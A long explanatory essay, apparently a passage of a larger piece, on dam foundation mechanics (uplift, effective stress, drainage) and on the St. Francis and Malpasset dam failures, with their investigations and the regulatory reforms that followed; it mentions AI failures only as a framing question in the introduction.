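# What engineers learned from the St. Francis, Malpasset, Vajont and Teton dam disasters, and whether AI failures could teach in the same way

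## How dams hold water and how their foundations fail

A dam is a barrier across a valley that holds back a river and stores its water. The water pushes on the dam, and the dam transfers that force to the ground underneath it and at its ends. If the ground can't carry the force, or if water gets into the ground and weakens it, even a dam made of good concrete can fail.

The St. Francis Dam, a curved concrete gravity dam north of Los Angeles, collapsed just before midnight on 12 March 1928. The official toll was 432, which Rogers says in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure* left out an unknown number of migrant farm workers. Malpasset, a thin concrete arch dam near Fréjus in southern France, broke on 2 December 1959. Duffaut and Larouzée (2019), in *Geology, Engineering and Humanities*, give 423 dead and many missing. On 9 October 1963 a landslide into the reservoir of the Vajont Dam, an arch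 dam in northern Italy, sent a wave over the crest that killed about 2,000 people, though the dam itself stayed standing. Teton, an earthfill dam in Idaho, washed out on 5 June 1976, killing 11 people. Engineers learned from all four disasters, which raises the question of whether people could learn from failures of advanced AI in the same way, or whether the worst of those failures would leave nobody able to learn.

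### Three ways to carry the load

A gravity dam is a solid mass of concrete, usually straight in plan and roughly triangular in section, held in place by its weight. Water pressure grows with depth, so the push is greatest near the bottom, where the section is widest. Friction between the base and the rock stops the dam from sliding downstream. The strength of the rock matters more than that of the concrete, which is seldom the problem. *Gravity Dams* (2016), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees non-federal hydroelectric dams, notes that the compressive stresses in such a dam are usually far below what concrete can take. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Gravity Dam Design* (1995) calls for sound bedrock, strong enough to bear the dam's weight and strong enough in shear to resist sliding. It also requires the designer to check for sliding along any seam in the foundation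 as well as at the base.

An arch dam is a wall that curves upstream, and it can be far thinner than a dam that relies on its weight to hold back water. The water compresses the arch, which carries the force along its curve into the valley sides, called abutments. For a simple circular arch, this force is the water pressure times the radius. A slice of arch one metre high, with a radius of 100 m and lying 30 m below the water surface, pushes on each abutment with about 29,000 kilonewtons (kN), the weight of roughly 3,000 tonnes. Concrete a few metres thick can easily carry this load. Malpasset stood 60 m above the river, and Duffaut and Larouzée put its greatest thickness at 9 m. But the rock at each end has to take the concentrated thrust and hardly move, and it may contain joints and faults running in any direction.

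An earthfill dam is a long bank of compacted soil with gentle slopes. With slopes of 3 to 1 upstream and 2.5 to 1 downstream, a bank 60 m high is about 330 m thick at the base and weighs about eleven times the push of the water against it, so the whole bank is unlikely to slide unless the ground below is very weak. Designers worry more about slumping slopes and seepage. Builders usually include a central core of clay or silt to slow the seepage. An earthfill dam can sit on softer ground than a concrete one because it can settle a good deal without breaking, but the water seeping through and under it must not carry off soil grain by grain, a process engineers call internal erosion.

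André Coyne, the French engineer who designed Malpasset, told his students that a dam has two parts, the artificial one and the natural one that surrounds it. He added that the natural part is more important and that nobody notices it (quoted in Duffaut and Larouzée).

### Pore pressure and effective stress

Soil has gaps between its grains, and rock has cracks. Below the water table, water fills these spaces, and its pressure is called pore pressure. Water can't resist sliding, so the resistance comes only from friction where grains, or the two faces of a crack, touch. That friction is proportional to how hard they press together.

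Take a horizontal surface some way down in the ground. The weight of everything above it, divided by its area, is the total stress. The water carries part of this and the solid contacts carry the rest. The part on the contacts is the effective stress:

effective stress = total stress − pore pressure

Ten metres down in saturated soil that weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre, the total stress is 200 kilopascals (kPa, or kilonewtons per square metre). If the water table is at the surface, the pore pressure at that depth is about 98 kPa and the effective stress is about 102 kPa. If a new reservoir uphill then raises the pore pressure to 150 kPa, the ground weighs and looks the same, but the effective stress drops to 50 kPa, which roughly halves the friction.

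Water pressure can build quickly under a dam that stands on rock. In *Gravity Dams*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission tells its reviewers not to assume that a flood will pass before its pressure gets under the dam, because in rigid rock with water-filled joints a tiny change in volume can transmit a large change in pressure. Very little water has to flow, so a foundation can hold dangerous pressures even when it hardly leaks.

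### Uplift, with a worked example

Uplift is this same water pressure acting upward on the underside of a dam, or of a block of its foundation. It cancels part of the weight that presses the dam onto the rock, and the friction falls accordingly. If friction is all that holds the dam:

sliding resistance = friction coefficient × (weight − uplift)

Engineers judge whether that is enough by calculating a factor of safety, which is the force available to resist failure divided by the force causing it. They expect failure if the factor is below 1.

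Consider a slice one metre long of a triangular concrete dam, 60 m high and 50 m wide at the base, with a vertical upstream face and water up to the crest. The concrete weighs 24 kN per cubic metre and water 9.81, the friction coefficient is 0.7, and there is no cohesion, meaning no bond between concrete and rock beyond friction. The forces are:

- weight: ½ × 60 × 50 × 24 = 36,000 kN
- push of the water: ½ × 9.81 × 60² ≈ 17,660 kN
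- uplift, if it falls in a straight line from full reservoir pressure at the upstream edge to zero at the downstream edge: ½ × 9.81 × 60 × 50 ≈ 14,700 kN

A designer who leaves out uplift gets 0.7 × 36,000 / 17,660, or about 1.43, and concludes that the dam will stand with a fair margin. Including uplift gives 0.7 × (36,000 − 14,700) / 17,660, or about 0.84, which means the dam slides. This is an illustration, not a model of any of the four dams, which had different shapes and foundations.

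The same section would just pass the usual check against tipping over. The US Army Corps of Engineers wants the combined force of weight, water and uplift to cross the base within its middle third during normal operation, so that the whole base stays pressed against the rock. In this example the force falls within the middle third by a few centimetres. A slightly narrower dam would begin to lift at its upstream edge, opening a crack. Reservoir water would enter the crack at full pressure and increase the uplift.

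Real gravity dams are often no wider than this one, so something besides friction must help hold them in place. Part of that help comes from cohesion, the bond between the concrete and the rock. The US Army Corps of Engineers asks for a sliding factor of at least 2.0 in normal operation, counting the bond, and the example would need a bond of about 400 kPa over the whole base to reach it. Good concrete on clean, sound rock may well provide that, but proving it is harder. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reports in *Gravity Dams* that borings often fail to bring up an intact sample of the contact, and that the surviving samples vary enormously in strength. It recommends a factor of 3.0 for dams whose failure would endanger people, but accepts 1.5 if the engineer claims no cohesion at all. The factor can be lower mostly because less has to be taken on trust, since these margins exist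 to cover what engineers don't know about the loads and the rock.

A dam can also slide on a surface below its base. A seam of crushed or clayey rock some metres down may have far less friction than the contact between the dam and the rock, and water can reach it too. Pressure builds up most where a permeable seam meets something watertight, such as a fault packed with fine material, because the water can't drain. The Commission considers unknown features of the foundation the greatest danger to a dam's stability. It gives the example of the Morris Sheppard Dam in Texas, which had moved noticeably downstream before anyone allowed for a horizontal seam beneath it.

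### Grout curtains, drainage and first filling

Engineers reduce uplift mainly with grout curtains and drains, which work best together. To make a grout curtain, crews drill a line of holes into the foundation near the upstream edge and fill them with cement under pressure, which seals cracks and slows seepage. They angle the holes to cross as many fractures as possible. Behind the curtain, wells or galleries let water out so that pressure can't build up. As a rule of thumb, the US Army Corps of Engineers makes the curtain two-thirds to three-quarters as deep as the difference in water level across the dam, and the drains at least two-thirds as deep as the curtain. For a 60 m dam with no water standing on the downstream side, that means grout to 40 or 45 m and drains to about 30 m.

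Drains do more for stability than the grout curtain. A curtain always has gaps, and a trickle through one is enough to raise the pressure behind the curtain if the water can't drain away. Grout also deteriorates. For these reasons, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does not let a designer assume lower uplift because of grouting alone. Tight rock also needs drains. The US Army Corps of Engineers wants them closer together there, because pressure will eventually build up and each drain relieves only a small area.

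The US Army Corps of Engineers lets designers assume that drains remove 25 to 50 per cent of the pressure at the drain line, or up to 67 per cent with special approval and supporting tests. If drains close to the upstream edge of the example dam halve the uplift, its factor of safety rises from 0.84 to about 1.14, which is still too low. To reach 1.5 on friction alone, the dam would need a base about 89 m wide without drains and 66 m with them, so the drains save a quarter of the concrete. Drains can clog, and the pressure may then exceed what the designers assumed, so someone has to keep measuring it.

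All of these estimates meet their first real test when the reservoir fills. First filling is the first raising of a reservoir to its full level, and until then the dam has never carried its design load. The push of the water grows with the square of the depth and the uplift grows in proportion to it, so the margin shrinks quickly near the top. For the example dam, without drains:

| Depth of water | Factor of safety, uplift ignored | Factor of safety, uplift included |
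|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 50 m | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 55 m | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 60 m | 1.43 | 0.84 |

The dam would reach the point of sliding at a depth of about 56 m. An operator who had watched it hold 50 m of water for years would have had good reason to trust it, but that record would not have shown that it could hold another 6 m. Measurements taken at a lower level are also of limited help. The Commission's *Gravity Dams* generally treats the measured performance of drains as valid only for the reservoir level at which it was measured, because a higher load can open cracks that were closed before.

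Engineers should fill a new reservoir slowly, stop at intervals, read the instruments and keep the means to lower the water again. The case study *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* includes a planned, controlled and monitored first filling among its lessons. But engineers can't always control how fast the water rises. Malpasset's reservoir rose in stages over five years, and Duffaut and Larouzée recount that heavy rain then filled the last three metres in less than a day.

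### What engineers knew in the early 1920s

Engineers had settled very little of this when Los Angeles drew up its plans for St. Francis in 1922 and 1923. Soil mechanics was only beginning. Bennett (2025), in *Review of Foundations, Abutments and Footings*, found that one contributor to a 1923 foundations textbook struggled with the theory of retaining walls because he, like the rest of the field, did not yet understand effective stress. Karl Terzaghi, the Austrian engineer who worked out the idea, published *Erdbaumechanik* in 1925, and many engineers date soil mechanics from that book.

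According to Rogers, the American engineer James B. Francis suggested in 1888 that designers allow for uplift by assuming full pressure at the upstream edge and zero at the downstream edge, as in the example above. Hardly anyone adopted his suggestion. After uplift brought down the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania in 1911, killing 78 people, more engineers began to warn about it, but textbooks still ranged from neglecting uplift to allowing for two-thirds of its theoretical value. Most engineers thought uplift depended on the permeability of the rock and the dam, and many believed that concrete was watertight. Rogers dates the end of the dispute over uplift to the early 1950s.

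Historians disagree about how much of an excuse this is. Rogers considers the lack of grout curtains and drainage under the abutments fairly typical of American masonry dams built outside the federal government. Bennett is harsher and relies on Charles Paul, who had been chief engineer of the Arrowrock Dam in Idaho and wrote the 1923 textbook's pages on dam foundations. Paul called grouting standard practice for high masonry dams, and he wrote of uplift that "all are agreed that it must not be disregarded", whatever they thought about how to calculate it. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because the knowledge was in print and in use on the large federal dams, but a city building its own dam did not have to apply it.

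Geology had a similar standing. Paul thought a geologist's report on the site "desirable", which in practice left the decision to whoever was paying for the dam. William Mulholland, the chief engineer of the Los Angeles water bureau, had a lifelong interest in geology. But Rogers reports that in January 1918 Mulholland told a meeting of mining engineers he could not get the money for a qualified geologist to map a tunnel his crews had driven through the San Andreas fault.

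## The St. Francis failure of 1928 and foundation geology

Mulholland wanted the St. Francis Dam because of that fault. His aqueduct, finished in 1913, carried the Owens River some 390 km to Los Angeles and crossed the fault in a tunnel, so a single earthquake could cut off the city's main supply. In 1922 he told the water commissioners that he wanted a reservoir on the city's side of the fault, big enough to hold a full year's water. Rogers, a geological engineer who has studied the dam's failure since the late 1970s, thinks other engineers took another fifty years to treat active faults as a threat to water supplies.

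Mulholland first chose Big Tujunga Canyon, but landowners there raised their prices as soon as the surveyors arrived. So he turned to San Francisquito Canyon, where his aqueduct crews had camped in 1910. The canyon has a wide, flat floor that drains through a narrow gap, which suits a dam well. The finished reservoir held about 47 million cubic metres, five times as much as the reservoir behind Mulholland Dam in Hollywood, which the city had just built to nearly the same height and design.

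### The site and the design

The two walls of the gap are made of different rock. The east wall is mica schist, which splits into thin sheets that slope down towards the canyon at about 35 degrees. The west wall is conglomerate and red sandstone with gypsum in it, and some of this rock crumbles when it gets wet. The ancient San Francisquito fault runs between them and passed under the west end of the dam.

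Mulholland had some idea of both rocks. His workers dug test holes in the sandstone and filled them with water, and the level held. Rogers thinks this misled him. As water soaked away, the softened walls fell into the holes and kept the level up, and no senior engineer was there to notice how muddy the water had become. Mulholland also said that John Branner, a geology professor at Stanford, had seen the site and liked it, but Branner died in 1922 without giving his own account. Mulholland rested one end of the dam on the schist even though he distrusted it. He had put that stretch of the aqueduct in a tunnel because he thought the rock too slippery to carry a conduit along the hillside.

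Nobody outside Mulholland's bureau checked the plans, although a board of outside engineers had reviewed his aqueduct in 1906. State law exempted cities with their own engineering departments from review. In *Reassessment of the St. Francis Dam Failure* (1992), Rogers adds that the bureau had become secretive during its fight with the Owens Valley ranchers, who were dynamiting the aqueduct to protest the loss of their water.

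Mulholland had built some twenty dams, nearly all of earth, but the canyon had too little clay or water for another earth dam, so his staff adapted the concrete design they had drawn for a dam in Hollywood. Edgar Bayley, who drew the plans, had a law degree and had spent most of his career surveying. Mulholland was busy from late 1922 with a plan to bring water from the Colorado River, and Rogers infers from the inquest testimony that he paid less attention to this dam than to his earlier ones.

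The engineers then made the dam taller. The 1923 plans were for a reservoir of 37 million cubic metres, the amount Los Angeles had used in 1922. The city kept growing, so they added 10 feet (3 m) in July 1924 and another 10 feet in July 1925, eleven months after the first concrete went in, when it was too late to widen the base. (In the 1992 paper, the first increase comes from a low wing dike at the side.) Rogers puts the total increase at 11 per cent. The water's tendency to tip the dam over grows with the cube of its depth. If the water rises in proportion, the dam has to resist about 23 per cent more push and 36 per cent more tipping on the same base.

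The base was also narrower than the city later claimed. Mulholland told the inquest that it was 170 feet (52 m) thick. Rogers estimates from construction photographs that it was 43 to 45 m.

The builders sank ten relief wells, 5 to 9 m deep, to drain the foundation under the middle of the dam. They put none under the ends, where the dam rested on the canyon walls, and built no grout curtain or drainage gallery anywhere. They left uplift out of their calculations because the middle had wells. Mulholland believed the dam had a factor of safety of three or four.

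### The night of 12 March 1928

The reservoir began to fill in March 1926 and rose by about half a metre a day for three months. In May 1927 the water came within a metre of the spillway before summer demand drew it down. By 7 March 1928 it was within a few inches of the spillway. Crews had plugged cracks across the dam with oakum and cement, and leaks had appeared on both sides of the canyon.

On the morning of 12 March the damkeeper, Tony Harnischfeger, reported muddy water coming from the west side. Muddy seepage is a warning of internal erosion, so Mulholland drove out at once with his deputy, Harvey Van Norman. They found that the leak was clear at its source and picked up dirt lower down, where it ran over loose fill from a construction road. They also saw a small clear stream where the dam met the schist on the east side. After about two hours they told Harnischfeger that the dam was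 sound and went home. The clear water was good evidence that the leak was not eroding the foundation, but it did not indicate the pressure under the dam.

At 11:57 that night a power line running up the canyon went dead. About five minutes later a wave more than 30 m high reached a powerhouse settlement 2.2 km downstream, where three of more than 120 people survived. The flood killed 84 workers at a construction camp in the next valley and reached the Pacific, 84 km from the dam, at about 5:30 a.m. Harnischfeger and his six-year-old son were probably the first to die. The official toll of 432 is a minimum, and *The Only Ones I Envy Are Those That Are Dead* (Spitzzeri, 2021) gives about 450.

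In the morning, one tall block from the middle of the dam was still standing. Both ends had collapsed, and on the east side about 400,000 cubic metres of schist had slid off the canyon wall.

### Why the first investigators blamed the west side

At least a dozen investigations followed, and the one California's governor ordered was the quickest and most influential. Its six-member panel included two geologists, which was unusual, and its chairman was Andrew Wiley, the leading dam consultant in the West. The panel met on 19 March, visited the site once, on 22 March, and reported on either 24 or 27 March (Rogers's two accounts differ).

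The board concluded that the dam had failed first at the west abutment, where water worked through the soft rock along the fault until it opened a channel under the concrete. It attributed the landslide to the flood, which burst through the gap, swung across the canyon and cut away the foot of the schist slope.

There was a reasonable case for this. The flood had scoured the canyon wall clean, leaving the fault visible to anyone who visited. The sandstone fell apart in water, as lawyers suing the city later showed by dropping a piece into a glass. The board also inferred from the wreckage that the west side had broken first. The largest piece the flood had carried away, a block of about 10,000 tons from the west side, lay farther downstream than the pieces the board had identified from the east side.

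But investigators had not yet found a whole section from low on the east side of the dam. Charles Lee, an engineer working for the city, and Ralph Proctor, who had supervised the surveying during construction, spent about three months matching the broken blocks to their places in the dam. The downstream face had been cast in steps of different widths, so the width of a block's steps showed how high it had sat, and the rock stuck to its underside showed which canyon wall it came from. Lee published the results in June, which showed that the identifiable pieces farthest downstream came from the missing section.

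Rogers also criticizes the board's members for taking no measurements and for accepting the city's drawing of the dam, which they could have checked against the block still standing. Before the board arrived, workmen had cut away the fallen power lines, which led into the landslide. He also complains that the first report on a failure usually gets most of the publicity, whatever its mistakes, and that engineers kept citing the board's report and ignored later ones.

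The historian Donald Jackson thinks politics made the board hurry. In March 1928 Congress was considering Boulder Dam on the Colorado River, now Hoover Dam, and Los Angeles badly wanted its water and power. Boulder was to be a curved concrete gravity dam, like St. Francis. In the Library Foundation of Los Angeles' *Catastrophe in California* (2013), a recorded panel discussion, Jackson argues that blaming the design of St. Francis, rather than the ground beneath it, would have cast doubt on Boulder. According to Rogers's guidebook, Wiley had been since August 1927 on a permanent consulting board for the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency planning Boulder, which makes Jackson's argument more plausible. But the argument rests on motive and timing, and a board with one site visit and a frightened public to answer could have made the same mistake honestly.

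The coroner's inquest focused more on who had been in charge. Mulholland told it that he envied the dead and said, "don't blame anyone else, you just fasten it on me." The jury concluded that nobody should leave a great dam to "the sole judgment of one man, no matter how eminent", without independent experts to check it. *Why Did The Dam Burst?*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that most investigators agreed that the dam stood on a poor foundation and had received too little outside review, though they differed over how it broke.

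### Rogers's reconstruction

Carl Grunsky, a former president of the American Society of Civil Engineers, and Bailey Willis, a retired Stanford geologist, examined the east side in 1928 and came to a different view. They were working for the ranchers downstream, who already had a quarrel with the city over water. Willis noticed flat terraces high on the schist. He concluded that they were the tops of enormous old landslides and that the east end of the dam had been leaning against one. Hardly anyone took this up. He published it in a trade journal, and he had recently infuriated Los Angeles businesses by warning insurers about earthquakes.

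Rogers found Willis's work quoted in a 1963 book by Charles Outland, a local historian who had watched the flood wreck his home town when he was a schoolboy. Rogers admits that he had walked around the canyon for years without seeing the landslides, and that they became obvious once he knew to look for them.

In Rogers's account, landslides in the schist had blocked the canyon thousands of years earlier. A lake formed behind them and filled with sediment, leaving the broad flat floor and narrow outlet that Mulholland found so attractive. When the reservoir rose, water got into the old slide again. It also built up pressure under the foot of the east abutment, where the builders had cut a steep step in the rock and provided no drainage. Rogers mapped the joints in the schist and worked out which wedges of rock could move. He calculates that two-thirds of the full reservoir pressure under the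 worst wedge would have lifted both the wedge and the concrete on it. Rogers gives this order of events:

1. The lower east end of the dam breaks, and water shoots through the gap and eats into the foot of the slope.
2. The slope comes down. It pushes the upper east end of the dam across the front of the middle section and briefly plugs the gap with broken schist.
3. The reservoir cuts through the plug, releasing a flood that peaks at about 48,000 cubic metres per second.
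4. The middle section shifts towards the hole on the east side. The west end loses its support and breaks as well.
5. The eastern half of the middle topples backwards into the hole, leaving the single block that people found in the morning.

He has several kinds of physical evidence for this:

- The power line broke only within the landslide, about 27 m above the crest of the dam. Its failure at 11:57 therefore gives the time of the slide, and a motorcyclist had ridden past only minutes earlier without seeing any flood.
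- Driftwood lay on the far shore more than a metre above the highest level the reservoir had reached, as if a landslide had thrown up a wave while the reservoir was still full.
- The pipe of a water-level gauge on the surviving block was bent towards the east, at a height that only a nearly full reservoir could have reached.
- On the west wall, brush and a dirt road survived down to a line about 15 m below the full level.

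The undamaged brush is the hardest of these to reconcile with the board's account. If the west side had broken first, with the reservoir full, the water should have stripped that slope much higher up. Rogers can also explain the 10,000-ton block. The landslide turned the flood into thick mud, and in mud that is two-thirds solids the block effectively weighs only about 2,000 tons. How far a piece travelled depended on when it broke off and what was carrying it, so distance alone was a poor guide to the order in which the pieces broke off.

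Other parts of his case are weaker. Outland's book includes a report from a family who drove past that evening and found that the road above the east abutment had dropped 30 cm, which would mean the slope was already moving. But at least two people who drove the same road later that night told the inquest they had noticed nothing unusual, and a step that high would have been hard to miss.

The gauge record is also open to argument. Its trace fell during the last forty minutes, but a real drop in the reservoir would have sent up to 400 cubic metres per second down the canyon, and people there saw no flood. Rogers therefore agrees with Grunsky that the dam itself was moving and carried the gauge with it. He gives the recorded fall as about 9 cm in the 1992 paper but 30 cm in the guidebook.

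One of Rogers's calculations conflicts with what happened. Assuming full uplift, he finds that the middle section should tip over once the water comes within 1.5 m of the spillway. The reservoir stood above that level for two weeks in 1927 and for 36 days before the failure, yet the middle section is the part that survived. Presumably the relief wells kept the real uplift far below what he assumed. Rogers warns against reading too much into such results, because in his calculations the dam fails in all seven of the ways he tested.

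*Invention & Technology* called his theory controversial. But Jackson and the late Norris Hundley, who are much less forgiving of Mulholland than Rogers is, also think the failure began low on the east side, according to The Huntington's *Lessons Learned*, a summary of their book *Heavy Ground* (2015). The side now seems fairly well settled, but the trigger is less clear. In the 1992 paper, rising pressure breaks the dam and the escaping water releases the landslide, while in the guidebook Rogers says the landslide started the sequence. An old landslide can't be the whole explanation, because Rogers cites a count of 254 dams worldwide that stand on or against one, and most of them have not collapsed.

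### What Mulholland should have known

Rogers lists fourteen faults in the design, and for most of them he notes when engineers came to understand the problem. In the 1930s they recognised that some rocks fall apart in water. They did not accept that concrete soaks up water until after 1945, or generally see the need for relief wells under sloping abutments until the late 1960s. Rogers implies that many engineers of 1923 would have made the same mistakes.

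Jackson answers by comparing St. Francis with other dams of the same years: the federal dams Arrowrock and Elephant Butte, and Exchequer, Don Pedro and O'Shaughnessy in California. He says that St. Francis fell short of their standard in grouting, drainage and cutoff trenches. O'Shaughnessy is the strongest example against Mulholland because it was also a city dam, built by San Francisco for its own water supply, and the trade press had described its construction.

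At the inquest, the city engineers named four reference books, which disagreed about uplift as widely as the rest of the profession did. Turneaure and Russell (1908) would neglect it, Morrison and Brodie (1910) made the two-thirds allowance unless there were relief wells, Creager (1917) broadly agreed with Morrison and Brodie, and Wegmann (1918) left it to the engineer's judgment.

Someone who had read all four could fairly believe that the ten wells were enough for the middle of the dam. The design of the ends is harder to excuse, because they had no wells and so needed the two-thirds allowance under Morrison and Brodie's rule, which they did not get. Bayley also testified that he had studied the designs of Arrowrock and Elephant Butte before he drew St. Francis without a grout curtain. The builders of Elephant Butte had installed one in 1914 and 1915.

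Rogers's defence holds up on the ancient landslide, since four prominent geologists saw the site and only Willis recognised the slide. Jackson has the better case on grouting and drainage. They largely agree about the decision to make the dam taller. Rogers thinks the second increase in height was probably the greatest single factor, and says that without it the dam might have survived long enough for someone to find its other faults. Engineers in 1925 already had the theory they needed to check whether a taller dam would still stand on the same base, and an outside reviewer would very likely have asked for that check.

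### What changed, and what was changing already

California had regulated dams since 1915, but not very effectively. The first law told owners to submit their plans to the State Engineer but set no penalty if they didn't. After floods destroyed dams near San Diego in 1916, the legislature gave the State Engineer real authority, but it exempted cities with their own engineers, so the law didn't cover St. Francis. The act of August 1929 ended that exemption. It gave the State Engineer power over the design and upkeep of every non-federal dam more than 25 feet (7.6 m) high or holding more than about 62,000 cubic metres. It also gave him three years to inspect existing dams. By November 1931 his staff had inspected 827. They judged a third safe, wanted further tests on another third, and wanted repairs or alterations on the rest, often to the spillway.

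The state soon used its new power to stop a dam that Los Angeles County was building in San Gabriel Canyon, which would have been the largest in the world. In June 1929 the contractor set off nearly 90 tonnes of explosive in the abutment, and within three months a large part of the slope had slid into the canyon. The State Engineer appointed a panel of one engineer and three geologists. In November they reported that nobody could build the dam "without creating a menace to life and property", and the state cancelled it, although the county had already spent $3 million.

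The effect on Mulholland Dam was slower. It was nearly a copy of St. Francis and stood above a crowded part of Hollywood. Several boards approved it after the disaster, but residents did not trust them and kept asking for an independent board. The state convened a panel in 1930. Rogers is inconsistent about its findings. He describes its report as openly critical in one place, but elsewhere says that the panel called the dam safe and that its chairman was rumoured to have warned the city in private. Another board found in 1931 that the base was too narrow to withstand uplift. The city has kept the reservoir at about half its capacity ever since, and in 1934 it piled about 230,000 cubic metres of earth against the downstream face.

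Senators from Arizona and Utah also pointed to St. Francis to hold up the Boulder Dam bill in May 1928, and Arizona's governor received his own *Report to Arizona Gov. George W.P. Hunt* on the disaster. As a compromise, Congress set up a board of engineers and geologists to examine the plans. The board reported in November that it preferred a site in Black Canyon, where the rock was better. It also asked for a quarter less pressure on the foundation, at least twice the capacity in the tunnels that would carry the river during construction, and a larger spillway. Congress passed the bill in December. Rogers says the review was a direct result of the failure, and the dates support this.

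California's registration of civil engineers owes less to St. Francis. The legislature passed a registration bill in 1925, but the governor did not approve it. Engineers who wanted to try again founded an association on 10 March 1928, two days before the dam broke, and public anger over the failure helped them get a law passed in 1929. The law had an obvious weakness as a safeguard against another Mulholland, because during the first months the state registered practising engineers on the basis of their experience. Mulholland himself became registered engineer number 2,779.

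The Bureau of Reclamation had also been studying uplift under dams, and a paper reporting its experiments came out in the same month as the disaster. Julian Hinds, who wrote it, had joined Mulholland's bureau that January. The federal engineers had been grouting foundations for more than a decade, and had appointed permanent outside consultants the year before. Rogers says that geological advice on dams went from almost absent in the 1920s to commonplace in the 1930s because of the failure. The failure surely helped, but the federal government was also starting to build much bigger dams, and its engineers would probably have wanted more geological advice anyway.

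The reforms worked even though the governor's board had probably blamed the wrong side of the canyon, because requiring outsiders to check the plans is useful whichever end of a dam broke first. The owners of Mulholland Dam ended up dealing with uplift, which the board had not blamed for St. Francis. When Los Angeles replaced the lost reservoir with two earth dams in Bouquet Canyon, the city itself invited at least eight outside engineers and geologists to examine the project. Proctor, who ran the site, wanted to prove that his crews were compacting the earth properly, so he developed a laboratory test showing how moist a soil should be to pack most densely. Engineers around the world still use it.

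But because the mistaken diagnosis was published and accepted, few engineers went on studying St. Francis. Rogers thinks that if they had, they might have discovered how water pressure inside an abutment can lift the rock and break the dam resting on it. Engineers learned this instead from Malpasset, which failed 31 years later and also had no drainage in its abutments.

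## The Malpasset failure of 1959 and abutment rock mechanics

André Coyne, who designed Malpasset without drains, knew more about arch dams than almost anyone alive, so inexperience can't explain the omission. He had designed Marèges, Castillon and Tignes, each in turn the highest arch dam in Europe, and was president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) from 1946 to 1952. In 1956 he told a symposium that nobody had ever reported the failure of an arch dam. His confidence rested on a long record. In *Cinquantenaire de la rupture des fondations et du barrage de Malpasset (Var)*, Duffaut (2009) counts nearly 600 arch dams in the world when Coyne designed Malpasset.

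### The site and the change of design

The council of the Var department wanted water for the towns and farms around Fréjus. The Reyran river is almost dry in summer and floods in autumn. Upstream of Fréjus it leaves a broad valley and cuts a narrow gorge through gneiss, a hard rock whose minerals lie in bands. Gneiss splits most easily along this banding, which geologists call foliation.

The first plan was for a concrete gravity dam at the upstream end of the gorge. Georges Corroy, a geology professor from Marseille who had never worked on a dam, studied that site. He judged that the reservoir would hold water and that the valley sides were suitable for anchoring the dam, but warned that the gneiss varied greatly and needed more exploration. A few borings showed that the gravel in the river bed was less than 4 m deep, but thick scrub hid the rock on the left bank (left when facing downstream).

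In 1949 Coyne's firm moved the planned dam 200 m downstream and changed it from a gravity dam to a thin arch, which was cheaper and gave a larger reservoir. Corroy approved the new site by letter in 1950 without going back to look at it. The arch would put much of the load on the rock Corroy had seen least of. He had considered faults only as places where the reservoir might leak.

The department had set aside 27 million francs for geological exploration but spent only 8 million. In 2019, Duffaut and Larouzée blamed economic pressure for the underspending. In *La rupture du barrage de Malpasset (France, 1959)*, Larouzée and Duffaut (2021) pointed out that the money was available, and suggested that the builders were in a hurry because inflation was reducing the budget's value by about 10 per cent each year.

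More borings might not have helped. Duffaut thinks the borings of the time would probably have missed the fault that mattered, and that even if engineers had found it, they would have thought it harmless because it sloped down towards the reservoir. Tunnels would have been a better test. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Burst of a dam* (2009) records that geologists had asked for tunnels into both banks. It adds that an ordinary diversion tunnel, to carry the river around the works, would have run into one of the major faults if the builders had dug it in the appropriate bank. They didn't need one because the river was often dry.

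The finished dam stood 66 m above its foundation and was 222 m long at the crest. Its middle section was 6.78 m thick at the base and 1.5 m at the top. The left bank was too low to support the top of the arch, so the builders added a heavy concrete thrust block there. UNC Charlotte's *Malpasset Dam Failure* calls Malpasset the thinnest arch dam in the world, and reports that Coyne had raised the compressive stress he allowed in the concrete from 2.4 to 4.7 megapascals (MPa). Duffaut rejects the first claim, listing several French arches with thinner bases, including Le Jotty (1951), which was 57 m high and only 3 m thick. The concrete held up well, and later computer checks confirmed Coyne's hand calculations.

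### Five years of filling and three days of rain

The builders closed the dam in April 1954. The department was still in dispute with a fluorspar mine whose galleries the reservoir would flood, and the next few years were dry, so the water rose only a little each autumn. Funding for the pipe network also fell through. By 1959 the department's dam supplied almost nobody, and Duffaut describes it as practically abandoned.

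Surveyors checked the dam's movement by sighting on targets fixed to its downstream face. They took no readings before filling began, so nobody knew how far the dam had moved under the first 35 to 40 m of water. Their July 1959 survey found that it had moved up to 17 mm, which was not alarming in itself, but the direction of movement had begun to turn towards the left bank. The results reached the department's engineers in November. No one had the job of interpreting them, and the engineers sent them to the prefect, who filed them.

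In mid-November water began to seep from the right bank, and the guard, André Ferro, noticed cracks in the concrete apron below the dam. Heavy rain began at the end of the month. On 30 November the Génie Rural, the state rural engineering service that looked after the dam, asked to open the bottom valve. The Ponts et Chaussées, the more prestigious highways corps, refused because it was building a motorway bridge a kilometre downstream and the water would have damaged the works.

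The rate of the final rise is uncertain. Duffaut and Larouzée give three metres in less than a day and the French Ministry for Sustainable Development gives four metres in under 24 hours, but Larouzée and Duffaut later wrote that the last four metres took almost three days. The river's peak inflow was about 150 cubic metres per second, and the valve could release only 40 to 50. Opening it on 30 November would still have released 7 to 9 million cubic metres by the evening of 2 December, roughly the difference between the reservoir's normal contents and its full capacity. That might have saved the dam that night, but it would not have made the abutment any stronger.

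On the afternoon of 2 December, about ten officials and engineers met at the foot of the dam and saw nothing wrong with it. They agreed to open the valve, and it was opened at about 6 p.m. The dam broke at 9:14 p.m., with the water still a little below the spillway.

The flood reached Fréjus in 20 to 26 minutes. There was no evacuation plan. Ferro had no telephone at home, but the wave destroyed his house too early for one to have helped. French accounts usually give 423 dead, including 27 people nobody could identify. The American case study *Malpasset Dam (France, 1959)* gives 421, and the University of the West of England's *Case History 12* gives 424. The sources also disagree about whether the 423 includes the missing, so the true number may be higher.

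### What the ruins showed

Much of the right side of the dam was still standing. On the left, the flood had left a hole of about 30,000 cubic metres in the valley side. Its two fairly flat faces met at the bottom like a half-open book. The upstream face had torn along the foliation. The downstream face was a fault containing about a metre of crushed rock. The fault passed some 15 metres below the dam and rose downstream at 40 to 45 degrees.

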